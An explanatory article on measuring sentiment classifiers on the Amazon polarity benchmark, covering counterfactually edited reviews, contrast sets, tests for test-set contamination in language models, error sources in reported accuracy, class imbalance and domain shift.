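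In the Kindle reviews, "free" was a naturally occurring cue for a negative label because people often complained about free books. The repair finds words that probably determine the sentiment, replaces them with antonyms from a dictionary, and reverses the label. It finds these words by matching sentences with similar contexts, as in the test for spurious words, but here the two sentences must have opposite labels, like "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". The negative sentence "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" becomes a positive one in which the book "sounded interesting", so "free" now appears once in each class.

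Training on both the original and altered sentences raised accuracy on the human-edited texts by 12 to 25 points. A list of 50 sentiment words supplied by a person worked about as well as 1,700 reviews edited by hand. But the method can only repair simple cases, because replacing single words produces no sarcasm and few of the qualifications that human editors used.

### Are edited texts a fair test?

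Models may fail on edited reviews because those reviews are strange, and there is some evidence for this. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. An SVM trained only on edited reviews scored 91.2% on other edited reviews but 58.3% on originals, so the editors evidently left artefacts, such as frequent use of "great", "best" and "bad". BERT's score of 95.1% on edited reviews after training on both kinds of text therefore partly reflects how well it had learned the editors' habits.

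*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) addresses a related worry, that edited texts are harder or have worse labels. A contrast set consists of a test example and one or more slightly altered versions, usually with a different correct label. Researchers who know the task write the altered versions without checking which ones a model gets wrong, because that would bias the set toward that model's mistakes. The team made contrast sets for ten datasets, including 488 IMDB reviews. To check the difficulty of the edited reviews, team members who had not written them labeled at least 100 original reviews and their altered versions.

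| Who labels the IMDB reviews | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% |

The edits barely affected the human readers, so wrong or ambiguous labels can't explain BERT's loss of 9.6 points. The comparison doesn't rule out unusual wording as a cause, because a phrase that people read easily may still be odd enough to confuse a model.

Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right. BERT's consistency on IMDB was 77.8%, so it made at least one mistake in 22.2% of the pairs. That is almost exactly the sum of its two error rates, 6.2% and 15.8%. If the 93.8% accuracy applies to these same reviews, BERT hardly ever got both versions of a review wrong. In nearly every pair where it failed, it must have given both versions the same label, as a model would if it missed the edit or responded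 to something the edit hadn't changed. Random confusion caused by strange wording would sometimes have produced two errors in one pair.

Tests on unedited text give better evidence that edited reviews teach models something useful. Kaushik and colleagues trained five models on film reviews and tested them on unedited Amazon reviews of beauty products, fashion, appliances, gift cards, magazines and software. With the same number of training texts, BERT scored 85.1% when half of them were edits and 80.0% when all were originals. Naive Bayes improved from 66.9% to 82.6% with the edits. One of the five models, which used an older kind of pretrained representation, did slightly worse. Strange wording in the edits can't explain the gains, because the test reviews were unedited.

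Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't establish that a model is free of spurious cues, because no editor can cover every possible change. Different editors also make very different changes. When two of Kaushik's workers edited the same review, their edits overlapped at only about a quarter of the positions that either had changed, and the share was lower for long reviews.

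### Edits by language models, and results for newer models

Language models can now produce edits far more cheaply than crowd workers can. However, *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) found that classifiers often scored higher on contrast sets written by GPT-4o than on the original test set. The paper concludes that such sets may be too easy to be useful, and suggests using them to look for errors first, then having people write harder examples of the kinds of errors found.

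A language model may also change much more than the sentiment. *RATE* (2024), which studies models that score the quality of answers, gives the example of a lukewarm but positive review of the film *Such a Long Journey* that complains of a "jumble of subplots". A language model rewrote the review as negative, then rewrote that version as positive. In the second rewrite, the jumble became a "rich tapestry" and every reservation disappeared. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would therefore mix the change in sentiment with the language model's writing style. Both rewrites have that style, so comparing them with each other removes at least part of the problem, though in this example the second rewrite is also much more positive than the original.

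Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits produce simplistic changes. They generated looser, more natural rewrites that resemble the original review but vary more in their language, and in some settings these were better training data than human edits. Such rewrites aren't always better for testing, because they may also remove the suspected cue.

Few results exist for newer models on edited film reviews. *FLUKE* (2025) made small linguistic changes to sentences from SST-2 and found that large language models were generally more robust than older pretrained models such as BERT, with Claude 3.5 as an exception. All the models had trouble with negation, and adding a second evaluative expression to a sentence could easily mislead them. In both cases the models mishandled genuine cues. The models tested are now well behind the best available.

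*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests whether models can tell misogynistic posts in a mixture of Hindi and English from posts that quote or condemn the same words. Simple classifiers had accuracies between 68% and 93% and classified both posts in a pair correctly at most 82% of the time. A strong language model agreed with the intended label on all 416 texts. This suggests that current models would classify most of the 2019 film-review edits correctly, but a newer model trained on a biased set of reviews could still learn the bias, as the experiments with added dates show.

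### An edited sample of Amazon polarity

A useful test of Amazon polarity would take perhaps 1,000 random test reviews and have the same editors make three new versions of each:

- One reverses the opinion and keeps the product, names and subject matter.
- One makes about as many changes but keeps the opinion, to measure the effect of editing itself.
- One replaces a suspected cue, such as a brand or an author's name, and keeps everything else.

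Editors must change the title as well as the body, since the title "Great CD" would contradict a body that now complains about the singing. Other people should then label all the versions without knowing the intended label. Making 3,000 edits would take about 250 hours at five minutes per review, the time Kaushik's workers needed.

Suppose a model is 95% accurate on the original reviews, 94% after edits that keep the opinion and 88% after edits that reverse it. Editing alone lowers accuracy by one point, and reversing the opinion lowers it by another six. The third version, which replaces names and brands, helps explain the six-point drop. If those replacements hardly change the model's scores for the two labels, the model probably missed the reversed opinion because of difficult wording, or relied on a cue that the editors did not replace.

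## Checking whether a language model has already seen the test reviews

Another advantage of newly edited reviews is that no existing language model can have been trained on them. Existing models may have been trained on the original test reviews, because buyers posted those on Amazon by March 2013 and the benchmark file has been available since 2015. The presence of benchmark test data in a language model's pretraining text is called contamination. Pretraining text is the large collection, mostly web pages, from which the model learns to predict the next token.

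Anyone can search a benchmark's own training set for copies of its test examples, but few developers publish their pretraining text. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, looked at the ten leading models on one leaderboard and found that none had disclosed training data. Testers therefore usually have to infer contamination from a model's behavior.

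### What exposure could add to a score

A language model's training data may include a test review as text alone, as text with its star rating, or as a line in the test file.

Seeing the test texts without their labels seems to raise a model's accuracy very little. In *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, Dubey (2024) tested BERT and GPT-2 on 25 classification tasks, including AG News and the five-star version of Yelp. Dubey trained one copy of each model further on the unlabeled test texts and another on different texts from the same source, then trained both copies on the same 50 or 100 labeled examples. Further pretraining on the different texts raised average accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Using the test texts instead changed average accuracy by less than half a point in either direction. A larger model, Mistral 7B, gave the same result without any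 labeled examples.

These experiments gave a finished model a short round of extra training, so the effects may differ from those of exposure during pretraining. The results still suggest that a model trained on millions of other Amazon reviews could score higher than one that wasn't, even if neither was trained on the test set.

Training on reviews alongside their ratings is a bigger concern, because the model could then recall the labels. Reviews and ratings appear together on Amazon's product pages and in SNAP's records. As with near copies in a training set, recall raises the score only on reviews that the model would otherwise get wrong. If the model would label 96% correctly without recall, and it recalls the ratings of a random 10% of the test reviews, its accuracy rises by 0.10 × 4, or 0.4 percentage points.

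The test file contains all 400,000 labels, and a model's training data may include several copies of it from different sites. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, pretrained small models on web text with varying numbers of copies of MATH, a test set of competition problems. Scores rose with the number of copies. Contamination should raise scores less on the reviews, because a good model already labels nearly all of them correctly.

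### The order-permutation test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether a model was trained on the test file itself. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log-probability of the whole text. The tester joins the test examples into one long text, first in the published order and then in many random orders, and compares the log-probabilities. A model trained on the file has seen each review directly after the previous one, so it should give the published order a higher log-probability. Every order contains the same reviews, so how hard each review is to predict has little effect on the comparison.

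If the published order is itself random and the model has not met the file, that order is equally likely to take any rank among the shuffles. With *m* shuffles, of which *k* have a higher log-probability than the published order, the *p*-value is

p = (k + 1)/(m + 1)

Suppose 2 of 99 shuffles have a higher log-probability than the published order. Then p = 3/100 = 0.03, because the published order would rank in the top three of 100 only 3% of the time for an unexposed model. If 40 shuffles score higher, p is 0.41, which is no evidence of exposure. If none do, p is 0.01, the lowest value that 99 shuffles allow.

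Oren and colleagues also developed a version that avoids this minimum. It divides the file into consecutive pieces and shuffles the examples only within each piece. For each piece, it subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the published order. A t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero. With 50 pieces, an average difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, t is 2/(5/√50) = 2.8 and p is about 0.003.

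To see how sensitive the tests are, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted ten shuffled test sets, most with about 1,000 examples.

| Copies of each test set | Test sets | p-values, whole file | p-values, file in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.10 to 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 10 | 3 | About 0.01, the minimum | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower |
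| 50 or 100 | 4 | About 0.01, the minimum | Effectively zero |

In another experiment with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at about four. Failing to detect a single copy may not matter much, since earlier work that Oren and colleagues cite found that one copy barely affects the score.

They then tested four open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight public benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value for a single benchmark was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of science questions, which they consider only borderline because they ran so many tests. None of the eight benchmarks contained product or film reviews.

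### What the order test misses

The test depends on the model having met the examples in their published order. It can therefore miss several kinds of exposure:

- Someone shuffled the file before training.
- The training text included only scattered reviews from the file. A copied block of consecutive reviews could show up, but only in the pieces that cover it.
- The model met the reviews one at a time on product pages. For Amazon polarity, this may well be the most common route.
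- The training text contained reworded copies. A project described in *soft contamination* reports high rates of these for reasoning benchmarks in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model.

The test can also give a false positive if the published order isn't random. For the world history file in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the p-value was effectively zero even for BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers. GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, gave the same result. Amazon polarity could have this problem too. Its creators split the reviews at random between files, but that doesn't necessarily shuffle the order within each file. If the test file kept the source's order, neighboring reviews may discuss the same product, and any competent model would assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

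Even when a check correctly detects that a model has seen the test texts, that doesn't show that its score is inflated. Dubey ran the order test on Mistral 7B after further training on 500 AG News test texts without their labels. The p-value was 0.015, compared with 0.33 after training on other AG News texts, but accuracy on the test texts was no higher.

The test needs the model's log-probabilities for text that the tester supplies. Anyone can compute these for a model with downloadable weights, but *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) reports that major providers of closed models increasingly restrict or disable them.

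### Asking a model to complete or recognise a review

Completion tests need only a model's written answers. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the name of a dataset, the split, a label and the start of an example, and asked for the exact continuation. They tried ten examples from each split and flagged the split if at least one answer matched exactly or two nearly matched.

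This flagged GPT-4 on both the training and test sets of AG News, on the training set of IMDB but not its test set, and on neither set of five-star Yelp reviews. It did not flag GPT-3.5 on any of the three. On the AG News test set, the overlap between GPT-4's continuations and the real ones, on a scale from zero to one, rose from 0.16 without the dataset's name to 0.37 with it. On the IMDB test set, it was 0.16 both times.

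If a model fails to complete any of ten reviews exactly, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't seen the reviews. A model that could complete 5% of them exactly would still have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of matching none of the ten. Fu and colleagues also point out that models often can't reproduce text they were trained on, because word-for-word memory usually requires repeated copies and is more likely in larger models.

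Recognising a text is easier than reproducing it. In *Data Contamination Quiz*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) asked models to pick the original example from a list that also included three versions with some words replaced by synonyms and the option "none". To correct for a model's habit of picking certain letters, they moved the original between positions that the model rarely chose when the original was absent. The table gives the estimated share of 100 test examples that each model had memorised. The lower end of each range corrects for lucky guesses.

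| Model | Method | IMDB | AG News | Yelp, five star ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Completion | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | Quiz | 82% | 91% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 | Completion | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Quiz | 46–55% | 80–82% | 12–13% |
| Llama 2 | Completion | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Quiz | 4–14% | 17–23% | 15–16% |

GPT-4's quiz scores are hard to accept as evidence that it had already seen the reviews, because a model might choose the original simply because it reads more naturally than a version full of synonyms. Golchin and Surdeanu offer some evidence against this: GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 picked the original at most 5% of the time for texts they could not have seen. But they did not run this control on GPT-4, even though it wrote the altered versions and had the highest scores.

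The quiz also doesn't show whether a model saw a review in the benchmark file or on the original website. It doesn't test whether the model remembers the label either, because all versions of an example have the same label. The 82% for IMDB therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 knew the labels of 82% of the test reviews.

### Testing on reviews written after training ended

A fresh-data test directly compares a model's accuracy on the test reviews with its accuracy on reviews posted after its training ended. The tester selects the new reviews using the same length limits, star rule and class balance. Recalled ratings can help the model only on the old reviews. The test works through any interface and covers every kind of exposure, including single product pages, but it can't identify which kind raised the score.

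Comparing a model's scores on old and new reviews is difficult mainly because the reviews also differ in other ways. Later reviews can be easier, as they were in *WILDS*, which would hide the effect of contamination. Newer reviews may also include more text written by language models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a version of MMLU that researchers rebuilt with strict checks for contamination. Scores fell and the ranking of models changed, but the drop could also come from harder questions.

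A control model helps separate the causes. BERT is suitable because it was pretrained on books and Wikipedia. Suppose a language model scores 97.0% on the old reviews and 95.8% on the new ones, while BERT, trained on the Amazon polarity training set, scores 95.5% and 94.6%. The language model's accuracy drops by 1.2 points and BERT's by 0.9, so contamination might explain the remaining 0.3 points. That figure could be too low, because BERT learned the task from old reviews and the passage of time may reduce its accuracy more than the language model's.

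Detecting such small effects takes many new reviews. At 96% accuracy, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 reviews and 0.1 with 40,000. The tester also has to collect another set whenever a developer releases a model with later training data.

### How reliable the detection methods are

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three detection methods on 25 models and found that they gave the right answer in only 201 of 335 cases (60%). The order test was not among them. The most successful method in one part of the study compares how a model handles the suspect texts with how it handles similar texts that it has definitely not seen. With good comparison sets, this method was right in 28 of 32 cases, but it raised false alarms when the two sets differed in ways other than whether the model had seen them. Amazon polarity lacks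 a good comparison set because the unused reviews in its source have been public for just as long.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested detection on models that were deliberately trained on benchmark questions and then trained further with reinforcement learning. A method that checks for word-for-word completion had an average AUC of about 0.54 to 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. The questions were about mathematics and science, so the result might be different for reviews.

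Lau and colleagues tested for memorisation without using log-probabilities. They asked models to predict single tokens of a text, with and without similar documents in the prompt. The added documents tended to correct wrong predictions on unseen text and to spoil correct ones on memorised text. On 11 open models, this method separated seen from unseen collections with an AUC of 0.95. On five frontier models available through commercial interfaces, the results were inconclusive. Two Claude models mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, while Kimi and DeepSeek models gave similar results on older benchmarks and on texts from 2026.

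A test that finds nothing may simply be too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for tests that average a score over *m* examples. The smallest contaminated share that such a test has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is

α = 2.486/(e√m)

Here *e* is the average difference in score between seen and unseen examples, measured in standard deviations of the unseen scores. If *e* is 0.1, a test on 1,000 reviews can detect contamination only if it affects at least 79% of them. With all 400,000 Amazon polarity test reviews, the threshold is 3.9%. Both thresholds assume that the tester already knows how unseen reviews score, which requires a large, well-matched comparison set. The formula is also only a rough guide for small samples, where it gave the wrong sample size in all nine settings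 that Shihab and colleagues checked.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination. Developers can search their own training text, and *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) argues that they should publish what they find. Zarzecki and colleagues consider open records of training data the most reliable evidence.

### A contamination test for Amazon polarity

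Nobody seems to have published a contamination test of Amazon polarity. The GPT-4 results on IMDB and Yelp can't replace one, because those reviews come from other websites and the two methods disagree so much. For a model with downloadable weights, a test could go as follows:

1. Take 5,000 consecutive reviews from the beginning, middle and end of the test file, in the file's own format. A web page that shows only the first rows would then affect only one of the three samples.
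2. Check whether the order looks random, by counting how often neighboring reviews share a rare word before and after shuffling.
3. Divide each sample into 50 pieces of 100 reviews, and compare the published order with 25 shuffles of each piece. At 91 words per review, this means processing about 12 million words per sample.
4. Run the same test on BioMedLM. If it also gives the published order a higher probability, the order isn't random and the test is invalid.
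5. Measure the test's sensitivity by training copies of the model further on one, two or four copies of a similar file in a known random order. This will probably overstate the sensitivity, since the exposure is so recent.

A tester could separately check whether a model has memorised the labels. If about 1.6% of the labels are plainly wrong, as in Northcutt and colleagues' Amazon sample, the test set contains some 6,400 such reviews. The tester could flag likely cases with a word-count classifier and keep 500 for which human readers agree on the opposite label. A model that classifies reviews by their text should rarely give the recorded label for these 500. If a language model gives it for 30% of them and BERT for only 8%, the language model has probably memorised some ratings. This comparison requires that BERT's training set contain no near copies of these reviews. Unlike the order test,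 this check can also detect memorised ratings that came from individual product pages.

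## Reading a reported accuracy figure

A score of 95% on Amazon polarity means that a classifier's output matched the reviewer's star rating, reduced to positive or negative, for 95% of a balanced set of reviews posted by March 2013. Any broader conclusion has to allow for six sources of error.

| Source of error | Effect on a figure of 95% |
|---|---|
| Sampling | ±0.07 points with all 400,000 test reviews, ±1.9 points with 500 |
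| Wrong labels | Lower it by about 1.5 points if 1.6% of labels are wrong at random |
| Leakage | Raises it, probably by a few tenths of a point |
| Spurious cues | Can raise it, but nobody has measured by how much |
| Class balance | Accuracy can stay at 95%, but precision on negative reviews falls to 76% where 14% of reviews are negative |
| Change of domain | Can lower it by a few points or by more than 40 |

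### Sampling error

If a model gets a share *p* of *n* test reviews right, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For an accuracy of 95% on 400,000 test reviews, the margin of error is 0.07 percentage points. This margin accounts only for the choice of test reviews. Retraining the network from a different random starting point can also change the score, so several runs are better than one.

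Small differences in accuracy between two models can be statistically significant. Suppose one model scores 95.2% and another 95.0%, and that exactly one of them is right on 12,000 of the 400,000 test reviews. The better model is right on 6,400 of these and the other on 5,600. If they were equally good, the difference would typically be √12,000 ≈ 110 reviews, so a difference of 800 is far too large to be chance. But 800 reviews is also few enough that the better model could have gained them by learning that reviews containing "install" are usually negative, and a significance test can't rule this out.

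The margin of error is much wider in many recent papers, which test on only a sample of the 400,000 reviews because running a large language model on all of them is expensive. A score of 98% on 500 reviews has a margin of ±1.2 points.

### Scores from 2015 to 2026

The best score in 2015 was 95.1%, from a character network trained on all 3.6 million training reviews. Models now reach 97% to 98% with far fewer labeled reviews, or none. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers trained on 10,000 reviews with language models that received only a written instruction. *DMDIntel* (2026), a study of how language models reach their answers, trained three of them on 150,000 reviews each. The margins in the table come from the formula above.

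| Model | Labeled reviews used | Test reviews | Accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character network, 2015 | 3,600,000 | 400,000 | 95.1% | ±0.07 |
| Naive Bayes | 10,000 | 2,000 | 88.2% | ±1.4 |
| DistilBERT | 10,000 | 2,000 | 93.5% | ±1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 10,000 | 2,000 | 97.2% | ±0.7 |
| Three language models in *DMDIntel* | 150,000 | 10,000 | About 97% | ±0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, prompted | None | 500 | 97.4% | ±1.4 |
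| Qwen3.6-27B, prompted | None | 500 | 97.8% | ±1.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, prompted with examples | 5 | 500 | 98.0% | ±1.2 |
| Kimi K2 (a trillion parameters), prompted | None | 500 | 97.8% | ±1.3 |

A score of 95% was the best available in 2015 and is unremarkable now. Sada and colleagues also tested a 397-billion-parameter model, which scored 98.0%, and concluded that the task, not model size, limits accuracy. The model classified only one more of the 500 reviews correctly than the 27-billion-parameter model did. These results are consistent with a ceiling near 98%, but the sample is too small to rule out a one-percentage-point difference between the models.

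Smaller models can also do well without labeled reviews. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) tested 38 models on 22 datasets without training them on any of those datasets. Qwen3-Reranker-8B, which rates how well a document matches a query, had the highest accuracy on Amazon polarity, at 96%. BART, a 2020 model trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another, scored 93% by treating the review as the premise and each label as a hypothesis.

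A prompted model's accuracy depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a low score can reflect the format of the test. Aarab asked language models to answer with a single letter. Qwen3-4B scored 94% on Amazon polarity, while Llama-3.2-3B, of similar size, scored 54%, close to guessing. Yet Llama scored 68% on AG News, which has four classes. It may have understood the Amazon reviews but had trouble matching letters to the two sentiment labels.

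### How much of the remaining error is real

If a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random and a model classifies a share *a* of the texts correctly, its observed accuracy is *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*. Solving for *a* gives

a = (observed accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e)

The crowd workers' judgments of another Amazon collection suggest that about 1.6% of the labels are plainly wrong. At that rate, a model with an observed accuracy of 95% would classify 96.5% of texts correctly, one with 97% would classify 98.6% correctly, and one with 98% would classify 99.6% correctly. At an observed 98%, about four fifths of the counted errors would be due to wrong labels. A further gain of half a point would then depend mostly on whether a model's predictions matched the wrong labels, either by chance or because it had learned a pattern in them.

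The higher estimate, 3.9%, includes ambiguous reviews. At that rate, a perfect reader could score as low as 96.1%, yet the models in *DMDIntel* scored about 97% on 10,000 reviews. Either Amazon polarity has fewer ambiguous reviews than this estimate implies, or models can predict the ratings of many reviews that people find ambiguous. People could check this by rereading a few hundred reviews that a current model got wrong, without seeing the rating or the model's answer.

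Leakage is probably a smaller problem for the current figures, because it helps only on the few reviews that a model would otherwise get wrong. But Sada and colleagues warn that the prompted models' lead over Naive Bayes may come partly from contamination. On a sentiment task with a lower risk of contamination, Naive Bayes scored 81.7% and the prompted model 73.0%. This result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't measure contamination in Amazon polarity, because the other task was harder for both models and Naive Bayes could learn that task's labeling habits from examples the prompted model did not have.

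How much spurious cues add to accuracy is harder to estimate. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of how language systems handle unfamiliar data, Yang, Song and colleagues (2023) warn that these systems' high accuracy "may be artificially inflated". The prompted models provide some evidence for Amazon polarity. They did not train on its labeled reviews, so they could not learn directly from them that "install" or a particular author's name goes with one label. Their accuracy of 97% to 98% suggests that a model can score that high without the dataset's own spurious cues, unless it picked them up from Amazon reviews in its pretraining text.

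Comparing a prompted model with a fine-tuned version gives a rough upper limit on how much the spurious cues learned in fine-tuning raised its score. Aarab's prompted Qwen3-8B scored 94%, and the version that Sada and colleagues fine-tuned scored 97.2%. The three-point gain includes everything the model learned from fine-tuning, including the answer format, how buyers use the star scale, and any spurious cues. The limit is rough because the two studies used different prompts and samples. It also doesn't limit how much the model relies on cues, since the experiment with "book" and "movie" showed that a model can depend almost completely on a cue that adds less than a point to its score.

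### What class balance hides

About 14% of the reviews in the source data for Amazon polarity are negative, excluding 3-star reviews. The share is nearly the same in a separate sample of 5,000 product reviews in *Information Types in Product Reviews* (2025), with 667 reviews of one or two stars and 4,012 of four or five.

Suppose a model correctly labels 95% of the reviews in each class. On the balanced test set, 95% of the reviews it labels negative are negative. Among 1,000 reviews in the source's proportions, 143 are negative and 857 are positive. The model correctly labels 136 of the negative reviews, but it also labels 43 positive reviews negative. Its accuracy is still 95%, but its precision on negative reviews is 136/(136 + 43) = 76%, so about one in four of the reviews it labels negative is positive.

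The balanced score also doesn't show how the errors are divided between the classes. These three models would all score 95% on Amazon polarity:

| Accuracy on negative reviews | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy in the source's proportions | Precision for "negative" in those proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95.0% | 76% |
| 98% | 92% | 92.9% | 67% |
| 92% | 98% | 97.1% | 88% |

Differences of this size occur in current models. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) tested Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini on 250 positive and 250 negative French product reviews. Overall accuracy was 95.4% to 96.8%, but all three models were significantly more accurate on negative reviews. The reported effect sizes correspond to gaps of roughly five to seven points. In a natural mix of reviews, models with that pattern would raise more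 false alarms than a reader would expect from their accuracy on the balanced set.

A developer who knows the proportions can correct for part of this. If a classifier trained on balanced data gives a review an 80% probability of being negative, the odds are 4 to 1. Positive reviews are six times as common as negative ones in the source, so the corrected odds are 4 to 6, a probability of 40%, and the label changes to positive. The correction assumes that the original probabilities are accurate. It raises precision but makes the classifier miss more negative reviews.

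### Accuracy on other kinds of text

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced BOSS, a benchmark for testing models on datasets other than the one they were trained on. While selecting datasets, they trained T5-large, a pretrained language model, on 30,000 Amazon reviews with one, three or five stars, labeled negative, neutral and positive. The task differs from Amazon polarity, but it is a useful test of how well training on Amazon reviews prepares a model for other text.

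| Test data | Kind of text | Classes | Average length in words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 3 | 55 | 90.9% |
| DSC | Other Amazon product reviews | 2 | 130 | 95.6% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2 | 229 | 92.7% |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | 3 | 132 | 89.3% |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 3 | 19 | 75.2% |
| SemEval | Posts on Twitter | 3 | 20 | 49.9% |
| DynaSent | Sentences that are hard for models | 3 | 14 | 47.4% |

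Accuracy stayed near 90% or above on full reviews, even of films and restaurants, but fell sharply on single sentences and posts. The subject can't explain the drop, because IMDB and SST are both about films and the model scored 17 points higher on IMDB. SST is harder partly because it has a neutral class and a sentence contains less evidence than a review. Rizgelytė (2026), in *Sentiment Analysis*, found something similar with simpler models. Those trained on Amazon reviews transferred comparatively well, while transfer between IMDB and the short reviews on Rotten Tomatoes was weaker than their shared subject would suggest.

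The result on DynaSent is low by design. *Emotions are Subtle* (2021) explains that DynaSent's creators first trained a model on Amazon, Yelp, IMDB and other reviews and used it to find challenging sentences. They then asked crowd workers to write sentences that a second model would misclassify. DynaSent is useful for finding a model's weaknesses, but not for estimating its accuracy on ordinary sentences.

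Different labeling rules also lower scores. In the Amazon data, "neutral" means a 3-star review, which often mixes praise and complaints, while a neutral post on Twitter may contain no opinion at all. The rules differ even among datasets of product reviews. *Information Types in Product Reviews* counts 3-star reviews as negative, and they make up 6.4% of its sample. If a model trained on Amazon polarity labeled half of them positive, its accuracy on that sample would be 3.2 points lower because of the rule alone.

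Yuan and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an early chat model, with instructions but no training examples. It scored lower than T5 on Amazon (85.6%) but far higher on SemEval (68.3%) and DynaSent (74.5%), so the texts were not the only reason for T5's low scores on those two datasets. T5 could have relied on spurious cues from Amazon or learned a meaning of "neutral" that didn't fit the new data. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

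Removing suspected cues has recovered little accuracy. Rizgelytė removed words specific to each platform and found small, mixed effects, similar to the gain of about a point that Wang and colleagues got on film reviews by hiding spurious words. Neither result rules out cues that the researchers did not identify.

Suppose a model scores 95% on Amazon polarity and 85% on reviews from another site. A tester can estimate more carefully how much each cause contributes to the 10-point drop by changing one thing at a time.

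1. Train the same kind of model on an equal number of reviews from the other site. If it scores 91% there, about four of the ten lost points come from harder texts or noisier labels.
2. Relabel the new test reviews using Amazon polarity's rule. If the original model now scores 87%, the different rule accounts for about two points.
3. Balance the suspected cues in the Amazon training data and retrain. If accuracy on the other site, with its original labels, rises from 85% to 86%, those cues account for about one point.
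4. The remaining three points may come from new vocabulary, a different style or cues that nobody suspected.

The parts can overlap, so they won't always add up exactly. Training on a little unlabeled text from the new site would help show how much of the remainder comes from that site's vocabulary.

### When the score stands for something else

Researchers also use Amazon polarity to study questions that have little to do with product reviews. A spurious cue affects each use differently.

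Developers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, for search and classification. *MTEB* (2022), the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, compares embedding models on many tasks and ranks them on a public leaderboard. Amazon polarity is still one of the classification datasets in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), a guide for developers, and in *VN-MTEB* (2025), a Vietnamese version of the benchmark. To test a model on classification, testers usually train a simple classifier such as logistic regression on its embeddings.

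A classifier trained on embeddings can use anything the embeddings contain. If software buyers complain more than book buyers, an embedding that separates software from books will score higher, even if it represents opinions no better. Its score would then overstate how useful it is for classifying sentiment on other sites. The ranking could also change, because the leading models are so close. Aarab matched embeddings of reviews with embeddings of the label descriptions, without training a classifier, and 10 of the 11 embedding models scored between 90% and 95%. Cues from the dataset are less likely to raise scores under this method, so comparing its results with the trained classifier's would help show how much those cues matter.

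A related use is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on a language model's internal activity to find out what information it contains. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) studied eight directions, each corresponding to an emotion such as joy or anger, in the activity of two small Qwen models. A probe that used only these directions identified the sentiment of Twitter posts with 88.7% and 90.7% accuracy. To test whether the models used the directions, the researchers removed them and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from equally large changes that removed random directions. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by an extra 2.4 points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger one. On SST-2, the extra losses were about 0.6 points and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

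Khan and colleagues then tried to correct the models' answers on 20,000 Amazon polarity reviews. Adding the emotion directions to the model's own score for each label improved accuracy. But a correction that used only the model's own score often did just as well, so a better cutoff between the two labels may explain much of the improvement. Reporting only the improvement over the uncorrected model would have made the emotion directions look more useful than they were.

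Some researchers look for such directions without labels, and need a case with a known answer to test their methods. *TOPol* (2025) used 9,986 Amazon reviews for this, on the grounds that a method that can't recover the sentiment of product reviews shouldn't be trusted where the answer is unknown. If negative reviews were more often about software, the method could appear to pass by separating software reviews from book reviews. *TOPol* reduces this risk by handling topics separately and checking the result with an independent sentiment classifier, though that classifier could rely on the same cue.

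The risk is greater for probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. One could add "This review is positive" or "This review is negative" to each review and train a probe to distinguish the true statements from the false ones. A probe that had only learned which products go with which label would succeed on Amazon polarity without detecting truth. Testing it on statements about geography or arithmetic would expose this.

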